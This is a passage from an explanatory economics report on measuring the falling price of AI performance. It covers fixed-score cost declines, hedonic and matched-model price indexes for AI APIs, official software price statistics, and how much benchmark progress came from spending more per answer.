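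If the log rate declines evenly between those two values, the price of a newly reached score falls about 37-fold in its first year and 9-fold in its second. The 13-fold average therefore depends on the mix of new and old scores in the data and is a poor forecast for any one score. A company whose routine work has needed the same modest score for two years should expect the 4.7-fold rate or less, while one waiting for last month's best result to become affordable may see a rate nearer 75-fold.

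The price falls unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that FrontierMath costs changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A straight line fitted to such a series gives an average rate that few quarters match.

The fitted rate also depends on the type of regression. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* (2025) measures cost per task on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The usual regression, which minimizes errors in cost, gives a halving time of 2.37 months. Minimizing errors in time instead gives 1.67 months, and a compromise between the two gives 1.99. These halving times amount to yearly falls of about 33-fold, 146-fold and 65-fold, respectively. The different score levels provide little independent confirmation, because the same few model releases set the prices for many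 of them.

For these reasons, it is better to treat 13-fold as the middle of a wide range. Huxiu also calls it a central estimate that changes with the models and statistical choices. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the trend at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but write that they "should not be read as exact".

They apply the same caution to their comparison with other technologies. They estimate that the price of AI performance has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These ratios compare yearly falls in the natural log of price. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper over 33 years, a log fall of 0.14 a year, while a 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices is a log fall of 2.56. Even a 5-fold yearly fall in AI prices would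 be much faster than any of the three.

The ratios are less comparable than they look, though. The AI series covers five years while the others cover decades, and TechSpot notes that its pre-2023 figures are extrapolated. If prices fall fastest when a product is new, a short early record will show a steeper decline than a long one. Researchers also keep choosing new AI scores to follow, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same product in 1973 as in 1900.

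### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

The study's best-known example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye estimate that reaching this score cost an average of $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model released on January 31, 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model of that generation, reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

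Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, as do TechSpot and Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). But OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, on that date, and the full o3 in April. The date fits o3-mini better than the cost does, because at o3-mini's launch price of $4.40 per million output tokens, $0.30 would buy about 68,000 tokens of reasoning for each multiple-choice question. If the model was the full o3, the fall took about 15 months.

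In either case, the example is far from typical. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months, to a little over half a cent. Even at the faster rate for newly reached scores, declining evenly over time, the price would have fallen only about 136-fold.

Part of the difference may come from a price cut. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI lowered Luna's price by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. Output tokens cost $1.20 per million after the cut, according to a price table published in September by the blogger Simon Willison (2026). At that price, $0.0004 buys about 330 output tokens. If the output price also fell by 80%, the same amount would have bought fewer than 70 before the cut, which leaves almost no room for reasoning.

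The estimate therefore probably uses the reduced price. If so, a factor of 5 in the 725-fold fall came from OpenAI charging less for the same model, and the remaining factor of 145 came from everything else. Willison also describes the GPT-5.6 prices as promotional, with a 25% increase scheduled for November. The increase hardly affects the frontier, because GPT-6 Luna had by then replaced its predecessor at about half the price.

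### Whether anyone buys the cheapest model

The fixed-score price is the lowest price on the market for that score, even if few customers pay it. In the invented example of models A and C, it fell 80%, from $10 to $2. If nine out of ten customers stayed with A at $5, the average price paid fell only 53%, to $4.70.

The cheapest offer may also be worse in ways the score doesn't capture. For example, the cheapest host of an open-weight model may be slow. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses the lowest price from any host so that differences in how hosts balance price and speed don't distort the trend. The resulting series is consistent, but its prices apply to customers who don't mind waiting for a response.

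Mira, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who approves the result, and that the price of a finished, checkable task would fall much more slowly than the price of an answer. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) accounts for retries by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $0.01 and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs $0.02 on average. By this measure, the lowest cost of complex quantitative tasks roughly halved every few months. The measure leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded, which can be the largest cost when a person has to do it.

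### Models tuned to the test

A method that picks the cheapest model above a given score tends to select models whose scores overstate their ability. If one small model in twenty scores higher than its knowledge of the subject warrants, the method is likely to use that model's price. Appenzeller acknowledged that developers can train on MMLU, deliberately or by accident. In a discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a commenter objected that later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, and the author accepted this as an important limitation.

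In Epoch AI's 2025 data, a single model, Microsoft's small Phi 4, has the lowest final price in 9 of the 21 series. If its scores overstate its ability, all nine declines are too steep. But Phi 4 sets no prices in the series based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers and models have no answer key to learn. On Chatbot Arena, the price of matching GPT-4 fell about 75-fold a year, faster than the 40-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. Tuning to exam questions is therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline, although models can also learn to please voters. Such tuning could still change the exact rate considerably, since Zhu found that removing benchmarks flagged for contamination moved a price index by 0.49 log points a year.

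### What the price combines

Appenzeller lists six causes for the falling price of a given score. Better chips, lower numerical precision and better software are serving gains, while smaller models and better post-training are efficiency gains. The last cause is competition among companies that host open-weight models, which reduces their margins. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also attributes the falling prices to competition and efficiency.

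The fixed-score price alone can't separate these causes. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited better inference and caching for GPT-6 Luna's lower price at release. But Luna was also a new model that scored higher than its predecessor, so the price cut could reflect serving gains, efficiency gains, a smaller margin or all three. Outsiders would need the weights, or at least the company's costs, to tell them apart.

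Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the decline came from investors covering AI companies' losses. A constant subsidy wouldn't affect the trend. But if companies sold at cost one year and at half of cost the next, the price would fall by half with no technical progress. At 13-fold a year, the price falls about 2,200-fold in three years, and changes in margins are unlikely to explain more than a small part of that. Such changes matter much more over a few months, as with the 80% cut to Luna's price.

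A fixed-score price also can't exist until some model reaches the score. When a new model solves problems that no earlier one could, a new price series begins and the existing ones don't change. Griliches had the same concern about computers larger than any previously on sale. Customers who need the best available model may see no fall in price. By late 2024, the price of scoring 42 on MMLU had fallen a thousandfold since GPT-3's launch, but OpenAI's leading model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 had.

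## Quality-adjusted price indexes for AI services

A fixed-score price tracks one level of ability at a time. Deflating all spending on AI requires a single index that covers both cheap, modest models and expensive, leading ones, including models better than any sold before. Zhu built such an index for text and code models sold through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. In the November 2026 version of the study, quality-adjusted prices per token fell about 40% a year (0.51 in logs) between January 2025 and July 2026. Matched-model indexes from the same price lists fell only 7% a year (0.07 in logs).

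The 95% interval for the 0.51 figure runs from 0.11 to 0.89, or a yearly fall of 10% to 59%. Changing only how the study measures quality moves the central estimate between 0.34 and 0.89.

### One number for capability

Zhu collected 21,024 monthly list prices for 3,208 models from 86 companies, mostly from old pricing pages in the Internet Archive. Each price combines input and output token prices in a three-to-one ratio. The quality data are 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The index covers the roughly 500 models that have both a price and a capability estimate.

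No single benchmark could have measured quality for all of them. Old tests become too easy to separate good models from one another, and nobody runs new tests on every old model. Zhu therefore estimated a capability scale, with one number per model, from all the scores together:

logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and the multiplier a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% about 1, and 88% about 2. The logit stretches the ends of the range, where raw scores bunch together. Going from 10% to 20% counts as much as going from 80% to 90%, because the ratio of right to wrong answers rises 2.25-fold in both cases.

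Suppose a is 1 for two tests, and the old test has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on the old test, a logit of 1, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the new test, a logit of −1, so the new test's difficulty is 2. Model Y, released later, is run only on the new test and scores 50%, so its capability is 2. The formula predicts that Y would have scored 88% on the old test. X's scores on both tests put X and Y on the same scale, even though the two models have only one test in common.

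Most of this linking in Zhu's data comes from ten benchmarks, called anchors. Each has at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later models. The study estimates the anchors' difficulty first, then keeps it fixed while fitting the other 54 benchmarks. This prevents a new test with few scores from distorting the whole scale, but it also lets a fault in any anchor affect every model.

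The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, which is harmless in a regression. If every model's capability went up by 10, only the constant would change, and if every capability doubled, the coefficient b would halve. Some other methods need a meaningful zero. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) defines the quality-adjusted price of AI as the observed price divided by a capability index. If two models sell for the same price and have capabilities of 1 and 2, the better one is 50% cheaper after adjustment. Adding 10 to both capabilities, which changes nothing about the models themselves, makes it only 8% cheaper.

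### Better models at similar prices

To turn capability into a price index, Zhu runs a time-dummy regression on 13 months of data at a time, keeps the last monthly change from each run and links these changes into a series. Every model on the price list counts about equally, however many customers it has.

The yearly fall of 0.51 came entirely from better models selling at about the same prices as the ones before them. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, and the adjustment for their rising quality subtracted 0.58. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations in 18 months, or 0.97 a year. Multiplying 0.97 by the median b of 0.56 gives 0.54, slightly less than 0.58 because each monthly change uses its own b.

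The matched-model index fell by 0.07, and the average price coincidentally rose by the same amount. Models that stayed on the market became slightly cheaper, while arrivals and departures raised the average.

The index fell mainly in a few months when new models appeared. Three months account for 63% of the total fall:

| Month | Change in log index | Part due to models already on sale | Notable new models |
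|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | +0.002 | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | −0.001 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | +0.001 | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano |

A matched-model index misses these steps, just as the official microprocessor index missed Intel's new chips.

When Zhu reran the regression without the new releases, the September step disappeared and the May step shrank by 86%, but the February step shrank by only 57%. Eight of February's fifteen new entries were older models new to the price data, so part of that month's fall may reflect gaps in the archive.

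With so few steps, the annual rate depends heavily on the start and end dates. The index fell by 0.81 in logs, or 56%, from January to December 2025, but its net change over the first seven months of 2026 was +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. Starting the series one month later, after the February step, lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

The first version of the study also included August 2026 and reported a fall of 0.73 a year. August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and only 9 of the 295 listings from July had a match in the August data. But 203 models had a price in both months under some label, and their median price change was zero. The apparent fall in August came from the change of source. After seeing this, Zhu dropped August, which meant overruling a rule set in advance. That would normally be a reason for suspicion,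 but the evidence for dropping August is strong, and doing so made the headline result smaller.

### Prices per token and per task

A weakness of the index is that longer reasoning can raise a model's benchmark scores, and therefore θ, without changing the price per token, even though the model uses more tokens.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and has two settings. The short setting uses 1,000 tokens per question. The long one uses 10,000, and its capability is one standard deviation higher. With b at 0.56, the regression predicts that the long setting costs 75% more per token. Both settings actually have the same price per token, so the regression counts the long one as 43% cheaper for its quality, even though it costs the customer 10 cents per question instead of 1 cent.

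A per-token index can therefore count a spending gain as a fall in price. This probably happened to some extent in February 2025, since DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are both reasoning models.

A price per task would avoid the problem. Zhu calculated one from the number of output tokens each model used on a fixed set of tasks. One variant of the index rises 0.31 a year, another rises 0.79 and a third falls 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so two-thirds of the per-task observations combine an earlier price with a later token count. The data therefore can't show whether a company changed how long its model reasons. The paper's November version withdraws the first version's per-task result because these data do not support it.

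It is unclear how the index relates to Roodman's estimate that the cost of a fixed score fell 13-fold a year, or 2.56 in logs. To get closer to Roodman's method, Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed capability. In logs, it fell 0.46 a year for models above the January 2025 median and 0.84 a year for those above the 75th percentile, both much slower than Roodman's rate. Roodman's series covers a longer period, uses different score levels and measures cost per question, so it includes any savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu's per-task data can't test whether such savings explain the gap, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data.

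### Suspect benchmarks and the distances between models

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may then score well by reproducing memorized answers. A common check is to compare models of equal overall capability from different periods. If the newer models do better on one test than their other scores predict, that test may have leaked.

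Zhu had planned to compare models released before and after each anchor's publication. This was possible for only three of the ten anchors, because the other seven are older than nearly all the models. All three showed a difference. A backup test, which compared models by year of release, found a difference in six of the nine anchors it could check: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC (science), and HellaSwag and WinoGrande (both common sense).

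Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so would other changes, such as developers training newer models more on school mathematics. Who ran the tests may also matter, because developers reported 40% of the scores on the anchors and 19% on the other benchmarks.

Removing the six benchmarks and estimating the scale again left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would mean the same order). The price index changed much more. The size of the change depends on how the regression deals with errors in the capability estimates, for which Zhu tried three methods:

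| Method | Yearly log fall, all ten anchors | Yearly log fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu chose the random-draw method in advance. It draws 20 capability values for each model that are consistent with the model's scores, calculates the index with each set of draws across models, and combines the results. The draws are made without using prices, so they add noise to the relation between price and capability. This makes b too small, at about 0.61 times the value from the best estimates. Regression calibration moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data.

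An invented example with three models shows how the index can change when the ranking doesn't. A and B are on sale in the first year, and C arrives in the second:

| | Price | Capability, first scale | Capability, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | $2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model C (new) | $2 | 2 | 3 |

On the first scale, one extra unit of capability doubles the price, so C would have cost $4 in the first year. It sells for $2, a fall of 50%, or 0.69 in logs. On the second scale, two units double the price, so one unit adds only 41%. C would have cost $2.83, and the fall is 29%, or 0.35 in logs. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and C is one unit ahead of B on both. The fall in logs halves because the gap between A and B is wider on the second scale, so each unit of capability adds less to the price.

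Something similar happened in the real data. With the best estimates treated as exact, removing the six benchmarks barely changed the average gain in capability, but it lowered the median b from 1.00 to 0.48. It also reversed the trend in b. With all ten anchors, b fell from 1.24 to 0.63 over the period, meaning the extra price for a more capable model shrank. Without the six, b rose from 0.27 to 0.49, meaning the extra price grew.

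The lower rates are not necessarily more accurate. The six benchmarks may have leaked, but they also provide much of the link between old and new models. Three of the four remaining anchors are the ones that showed a difference in the test Zhu had originally planned. The scale ranks models much as Epoch AI's capability index does, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but a rank correlation can't show whether the distances between models are right.

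A single number may also be inadequate. Most pairs of anchors rank models similarly, but GSM8K agrees poorly with the older knowledge tests, perhaps because mathematics and general knowledge are partly separate abilities. If so, the value of θ depends on the mix of tests people happened to run.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. All six central estimates are at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate, but without the six benchmarks, the data are still consistent with equal rates.

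### Weighting models by use

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices fell much faster, by 71% a year (1.24 in logs) from February 2024 to October 2026. It used weekly data from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens customers buy from each model. The regression gives more weight to heavily used models and controls for capability, output speed, the amount of text a model can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open.

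The matched-model index from the same data fell 14% a year with equal weights. When weighted by usage, it rose about 11% a year, largely because two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, started at promotional prices that their developers later raised. The average price customers paid per token fell 17% a year, or 0.19 in logs, so most of the 1.24 came from improvements in the models people were using.

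The same data show that customers on OpenRouter leave old models, whereas Byrne and his co-authors could not tell whether Intel's customers got hidden discounts on old chips or stopped buying them. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, without any price change. An index that keeps giving such a model full weight tracks a price that few people still pay.

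Usage also seems to matter in Zhu's data. For 56 models with usage figures for 2025, a hedonic index fell 1.94 a year in logs with models weighted equally and 3.07 with models weighted by tokens. The intervals are wide and overlap, but even the equal-weight index fell more than twice as fast as the main index that year. Restricting the sample to models that customers used may have mattered as much as the weights.

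Token weights have their own bias toward cheap models. At equal token volume, a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens counts as much as one that costs $10, although it brings in 1% as much revenue. A deflator for spending would normally use spending weights. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since most are software developers who can switch models by changing one line of text. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data and probably switch more slowly.

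The extra controls could make the measured price decline steeper or shallower. If new models are faster, controlling for speed raises their measured quality and makes the decline steeper. If reasoning models have low per-token prices for their capability, controlling for reasoning removes part of that price difference from the trend and makes the decline shallower. This reduces the error from counting long reasoning as a price decline, but it doesn't correct for reasoning models using more tokens over time.

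An earlier index, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), appears in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025). It shows that quality-adjusted prices fell by an average of 80% in two years, or about 0.88 a year in natural logs. According to Zhu, the figure covers March 2023 to January 2025, includes image and audio models, and uses weights from an assumed pattern of demand. The OECD's 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports a fall of nearly 80% for text models alone between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 0.7 a year in natural logs.

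The OECD measures the quality of text models with a weighted average of benchmark results. On a plain average of test scores, going from 50% to 60% counts as much as going from 85% to 95%. On a logit scale, the second improvement is three times as large. The OECD's distances between models therefore differ from Zhu's, even where the rankings agree.

The OECD also tries to account for reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but don't see. Its methods note, *AIKoD data*, gives the adjusted price as the output price multiplied by the ratio of visible tokens to all output tokens. For a model that writes 1,000 visible tokens and 3,000 hidden ones, this formula would cut the price to a quarter, but customers actually pay four times the output price per visible token. Presumably the ratio is inverted only in the note, and the calculation uses the correct one. The adjustment covers only hidden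 tokens, and the OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the cost of using AI may rise even as the index falls.

| Index | Period | Weights | Yearly change in logs | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Equal | −0.07 | −7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Equal | −0.51 | −40% |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Feb 2024–Oct 2026 | Tokens | −1.24 | −71% |
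| André and colleagues, all types of model | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | Assumed demand | −0.88 | −58% |
| OECD, text models | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | Not stated in the brief | about −0.7 | about −50% |

The indexes cover different periods, which could explain some of the differences. Zhu's window leaves out 2023 and 2024 and includes seven months of 2026 without a decline. But the gaps are large enough to matter when the indexes are used as deflators. If spending on AI services doubled in a year, the matched-model index would imply that the quantity of AI services rose 2.1-fold, compared with 3.3-fold for Zhu's main index and 6.9-fold for the token-weighted index of Zhang and colleagues.

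### Official prices for software

US consumer price statistics make no such adjustment for AI. BLS prices consumer software with matched models and no hedonic correction, and until September 2026 BEA used that index unchanged in the national accounts.

The method attracted attention in early 2026, when the price index for "computer software and accessories" jumped. The index had fallen about 5% a year for a quarter of a century. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) describes how it rose at an annual rate of 73% from November 2025 to March 2026. The category makes up only 1.2% of the national accounts' core index of consumer prices, which excludes food and energy, but it added about two-thirds of a percentage point to core inflation of 4.4%.

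Barbarino and colleagues suspect that part of the increase is a measurement error. When software came in boxes, shops had to discount the old version once a new one came out. Subscription software changes every few weeks and the old version disappears, so there is no discount to record. Companies may also raise the price of a subscription because customers use its AI features more. If a subscription goes from $20 to $24 a month while use doubles, the index rises 20%, but the price per use has fallen 40%.

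To see how much quality might matter, they compared three pairs of models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on a range of benchmarks. The average improvement over the four months was 39.4% across 117 comparisons. They assumed that a quarter of this gain carried over to consumer software, which gives a quality improvement of 9.85%, or 32.6% at an annual rate. They estimated that software prices had risen at an annual rate of 74.3%, so the quality-adjusted rise is 31% (1.743 ÷ 1.326).

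The result depends almost entirely on how much of the gain is assumed to carry over. Software prices rise only about 2% if half of it does and fall 36% if all of it does. The average is also hard to interpret, because gains of the same size on Zhu's scale can be very different percentages. A score that goes from 10% to 20% has improved by 100%, while one that goes from 80% to 90% has improved by 12.5%. Neither percentage measures how much more a customer would pay. The category also includes video games, which may gain little from a better score in mathematics or law. Barbarino and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark gains probably overstate the improvement in consumer software.

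Their other correction looks wrong. The BLS index includes flash drives and blank discs, but the spending category in the national accounts doesn't. They estimated that these items had a weight of 30% and rose at an annual rate of 71%, about as fast as software. Removing them should leave a software-only index, which rose 74%. Instead, they subtracted the items' contribution and kept software's weight at 70%, which gives 52%. With the full weight on software, the mismatch in coverage explains almost none of the jump, and the adjusted rise with a quarter of the benchmark gain is 31%, not the 22% in their results.

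The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) then announced that a composite would replace the BLS consumer index from September 30. The composite combines that index with producer prices for game software and for hosting and similar services. It matches the products in the category better, but the announcement doesn't mention adjusting for quality. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) reports that analysts expected this change and two others, to investment advice and legal services, to lower core inflation by about 0.2 points in total. Axios considered the changes technically sound but badly timed, because the president had recently fired the head of BLS and was demanding lower interest rates.

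Brookings' *Counting AI* (Makridis and Brynjolfsson, 2026) argues that official deflators miss improvements when a company adds AI to an existing product without changing its price. It suggests that statistical agencies develop experimental price indexes for software that use benchmark scores, reliability data or user ratings to measure quality.

A hedonic version of this proposal would at least estimate the value of a better score from market prices, whereas Barbarino and colleagues assumed it. Zhu considers such an adjustment feasible with public data, provided the agency publishes the choices behind it and the range of results they produce. But the choice of anchor benchmarks alone can halve the measured price decline, and the agency would have to defend that choice to a public that already distrusts much smaller revisions. It would also need data on what consumers buy, since Zhu's prices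 cover only API services, not consumer subscriptions or AI features inside other products.

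## How much benchmark progress came from spending more per answer

To separate spending gains from capability gains, researchers need each model's test score and the full cost of running the test. Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT assembled a large dataset of these scores and costs for *The Price of Progress*, published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026.

One study found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a science exam, about half of the rise in scores was associated with higher spending.

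### Cost, score and time

The researchers took token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and multiplied them by token prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. They used the lowest price when several companies hosted a model. Each change in a model's price adds another data point, so GPQA Diamond has 138 data points for 93 models. AIME, a practice version of an American high-school mathematics competition, has 109, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, has only 21.

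Their first regression relates cost to score and time:

log cost = constant + b × logit(score) + c × time

Here c is the yearly change in the cost of a given score. The main sample excludes models that scored lower and cost more than an earlier model, since a customer who cares only about score and cost would not choose them. In this sample, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but the interval is 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall. With every model included, the estimates are lower, at 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond, 7.0-fold on AIME and 1.6-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

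A second pair of regressions explains the score instead of the cost:

logit(score) = constant + g × time

logit(score) = constant + h × time + k × log cost

The coefficient g is the total yearly gain, h is the yearly gain at a given cost, and k is the gain from spending ten times as much. The factor of ten follows from the published coefficients, which are consistent with each other only if cost is in base-10 logs.

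| | Yearly gain (logits) | Yearly gain at fixed cost | Share that went with spending | Gain from tenfold spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% | 0.73 |
| AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% | 1.50 |

A score of 50% on GPQA Diamond would rise to 79% in a year on the overall trend, but only to 66% at a fixed cost.

Ten times the spending adds more on AIME than on the other two tests, even though increased spending accounts for a low share of the gain on AIME. The total gain equals the gain at fixed cost plus k times the yearly growth in log cost, so the table also shows how fast costs rose in each sample. They rose about 12-fold a year for GPQA Diamond and about twofold for AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

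The result for GPQA Diamond is less certain when the sample includes only the seven record-setting models. Their scores rose by 1.00 a year whether or not the regression controlled for cost. For the five record-setters on AIME, the regression implies that spending more lowers the score. These samples are too small to settle how much spending contributed. *The Price of Progress* also compares the record-setters' trend of 1.00 with the cost-adjusted 0.68 from the larger sample, which would attribute about a third of the improvement to spending.

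The 48% includes gains from building bigger models as well as from longer reasoning, because the regressions compare different models and larger models cost more per token.

### The same improvement measured in two directions

The two sets of regressions describe one improvement. Suppose the best available score depends on the log of the cost and on the date. Over a short period, the score changes for two reasons:

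change in score = k × change in log cost + h × time passed

To follow the price of a fixed score, set the change in score to zero and solve for the cost:

yearly fall in log cost at a fixed score = h ÷ k

The fixed-score price therefore falls at a rate equal to the fixed-budget score gain divided by the slope of the score on log cost. On a chart of score against log cost, the curve for the best models moves up and to the left each year. The gain in the fixed-budget score is the vertical distance between the old curve and the new one, and the fall in the fixed-score price is the horizontal distance, so citing both as separate signs of progress counts the same improvement twice.

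The size of the price fall depends heavily on the slope. Suppose scores on two tests rise by 0.6 logits a year at a fixed cost. On the first, ten times the spending adds 1.2 logits, so the price of a given score falls by half a power of ten, or about threefold, a year. On the second, ten times the spending adds only 0.3 logits, so the price falls 100-fold a year. The models improved equally on both tests, but the price fell more on the second because raising an old model's score there took much more spending.

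This may be one reason prices fall fastest at high scores, where extra spending usually raises scores less. In the GPQA Diamond data, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. *The Price of Progress* suggests other reasons, such as more use of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

For GPQA Diamond, the formula gives a yearly price fall of 0.68 ÷ 0.57 = 1.19 powers of ten, or 16-fold. The cost regression gave 5.3-fold from the same models. The estimates differ because the models are scattered around the fitted surface. With such scatter, a regression that predicts the score underestimates the slope k, and one that predicts the cost overestimates it. The WeirdML halving times differed for a similar reason. If the 5.3-fold estimate is right, k must be about 0.72, and spending accounts for 60% of the yearly gain instead of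 48%. These data are therefore consistent with a yearly price fall of 5- to 16-fold, and the slower the fall, the larger the share of progress associated with spending.

The same equation explains how record scores can get more expensive while every old score gets cheaper to match. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold, but the next small gain takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. Records on the three benchmarks followed this pattern. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified, which is hard for a small university group to afford.

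### Competition, hardware and algorithms

Gundlach and his co-authors split the price fall among competition, better hardware and algorithmic progress. They assumed that open-weight models sell for close to what they cost to serve, because any company can host them. A closed model's price can also fall because its developer accepts a smaller margin. They therefore took the difference between the trend for all models and the trend for open-weight models as the effect of competition. They then divided the open-weight trend by the yearly improvement in hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given hardware performance falls 30% a year. They called the rest algorithmic progress.

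| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Price fall, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The last three rows multiply to give the first, apart from rounding. The two estimates for algorithms are close, but both depend on the choice of sample. Across all open-weight models, including those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. This is less than the assumed gain from hardware, so the same calculation would imply that algorithms got worse.

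In an earlier version of their analysis, posted on LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explained that "algorithms" includes lower numerical precision and better scheduling of requests, as well as smaller models that do the same work. The label therefore combines serving gains with efficiency gains. It may also include some hardware progress, since a hardware trend based on arithmetic speed misses improvements in memory and in the links between chips.

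The assumption about open-weight prices is the hardest part to check. A constant markup doesn't bias the estimate for algorithms. But if the cheapest host cut its markup from 50% to 10% in a year, the price would fall 27% with no technical change, and the estimate on GPQA Diamond should be 2.4 instead of 3.2.

Prices for the same open-weight model vary widely between companies. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price, partly because they noticed that the model's developer often charges much more than other hosts. When a reader questioned whether even the lowest price equals the cost of serving, they agreed that many hosts still set their prices for fast service. The only evidence on costs they could point to was a theoretical model.

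The competition estimate also assumes that open and closed models improve technically at the same rate. If closed developers found better ways to build small models and kept them secret, the calculation would attribute their technical lead to shrinking margins. The 1.2 for GPQA Diamond is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, and the 2.5 for AIME could come from either cause. A more direct test would be to compare InferenceX's estimates of the cost of serving a particular open-weight model with the hosts' prices, month by month, to see whether margins had changed.

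### ARC-AGI and the cost of a puzzle

ARC-AGI is a series of tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, a model sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on the first version in 2024. In December of that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

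The costs of these runs are estimates, because the preview had no public price. ARC Prize has revised them twice, most recently using the price of a later model, o3-pro. The current estimates are $26 a puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one, so the larger run cost about 175 times as much per puzzle and scored 12 points higher.

Later models made both scores cheap. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for that model at several levels of reasoning, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives results for a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026:

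| ARC-AGI-1 | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts (December 2024) | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts (December 2024) | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Opus 4.8, low reasoning (2026) | 88.0% | $0.67 |
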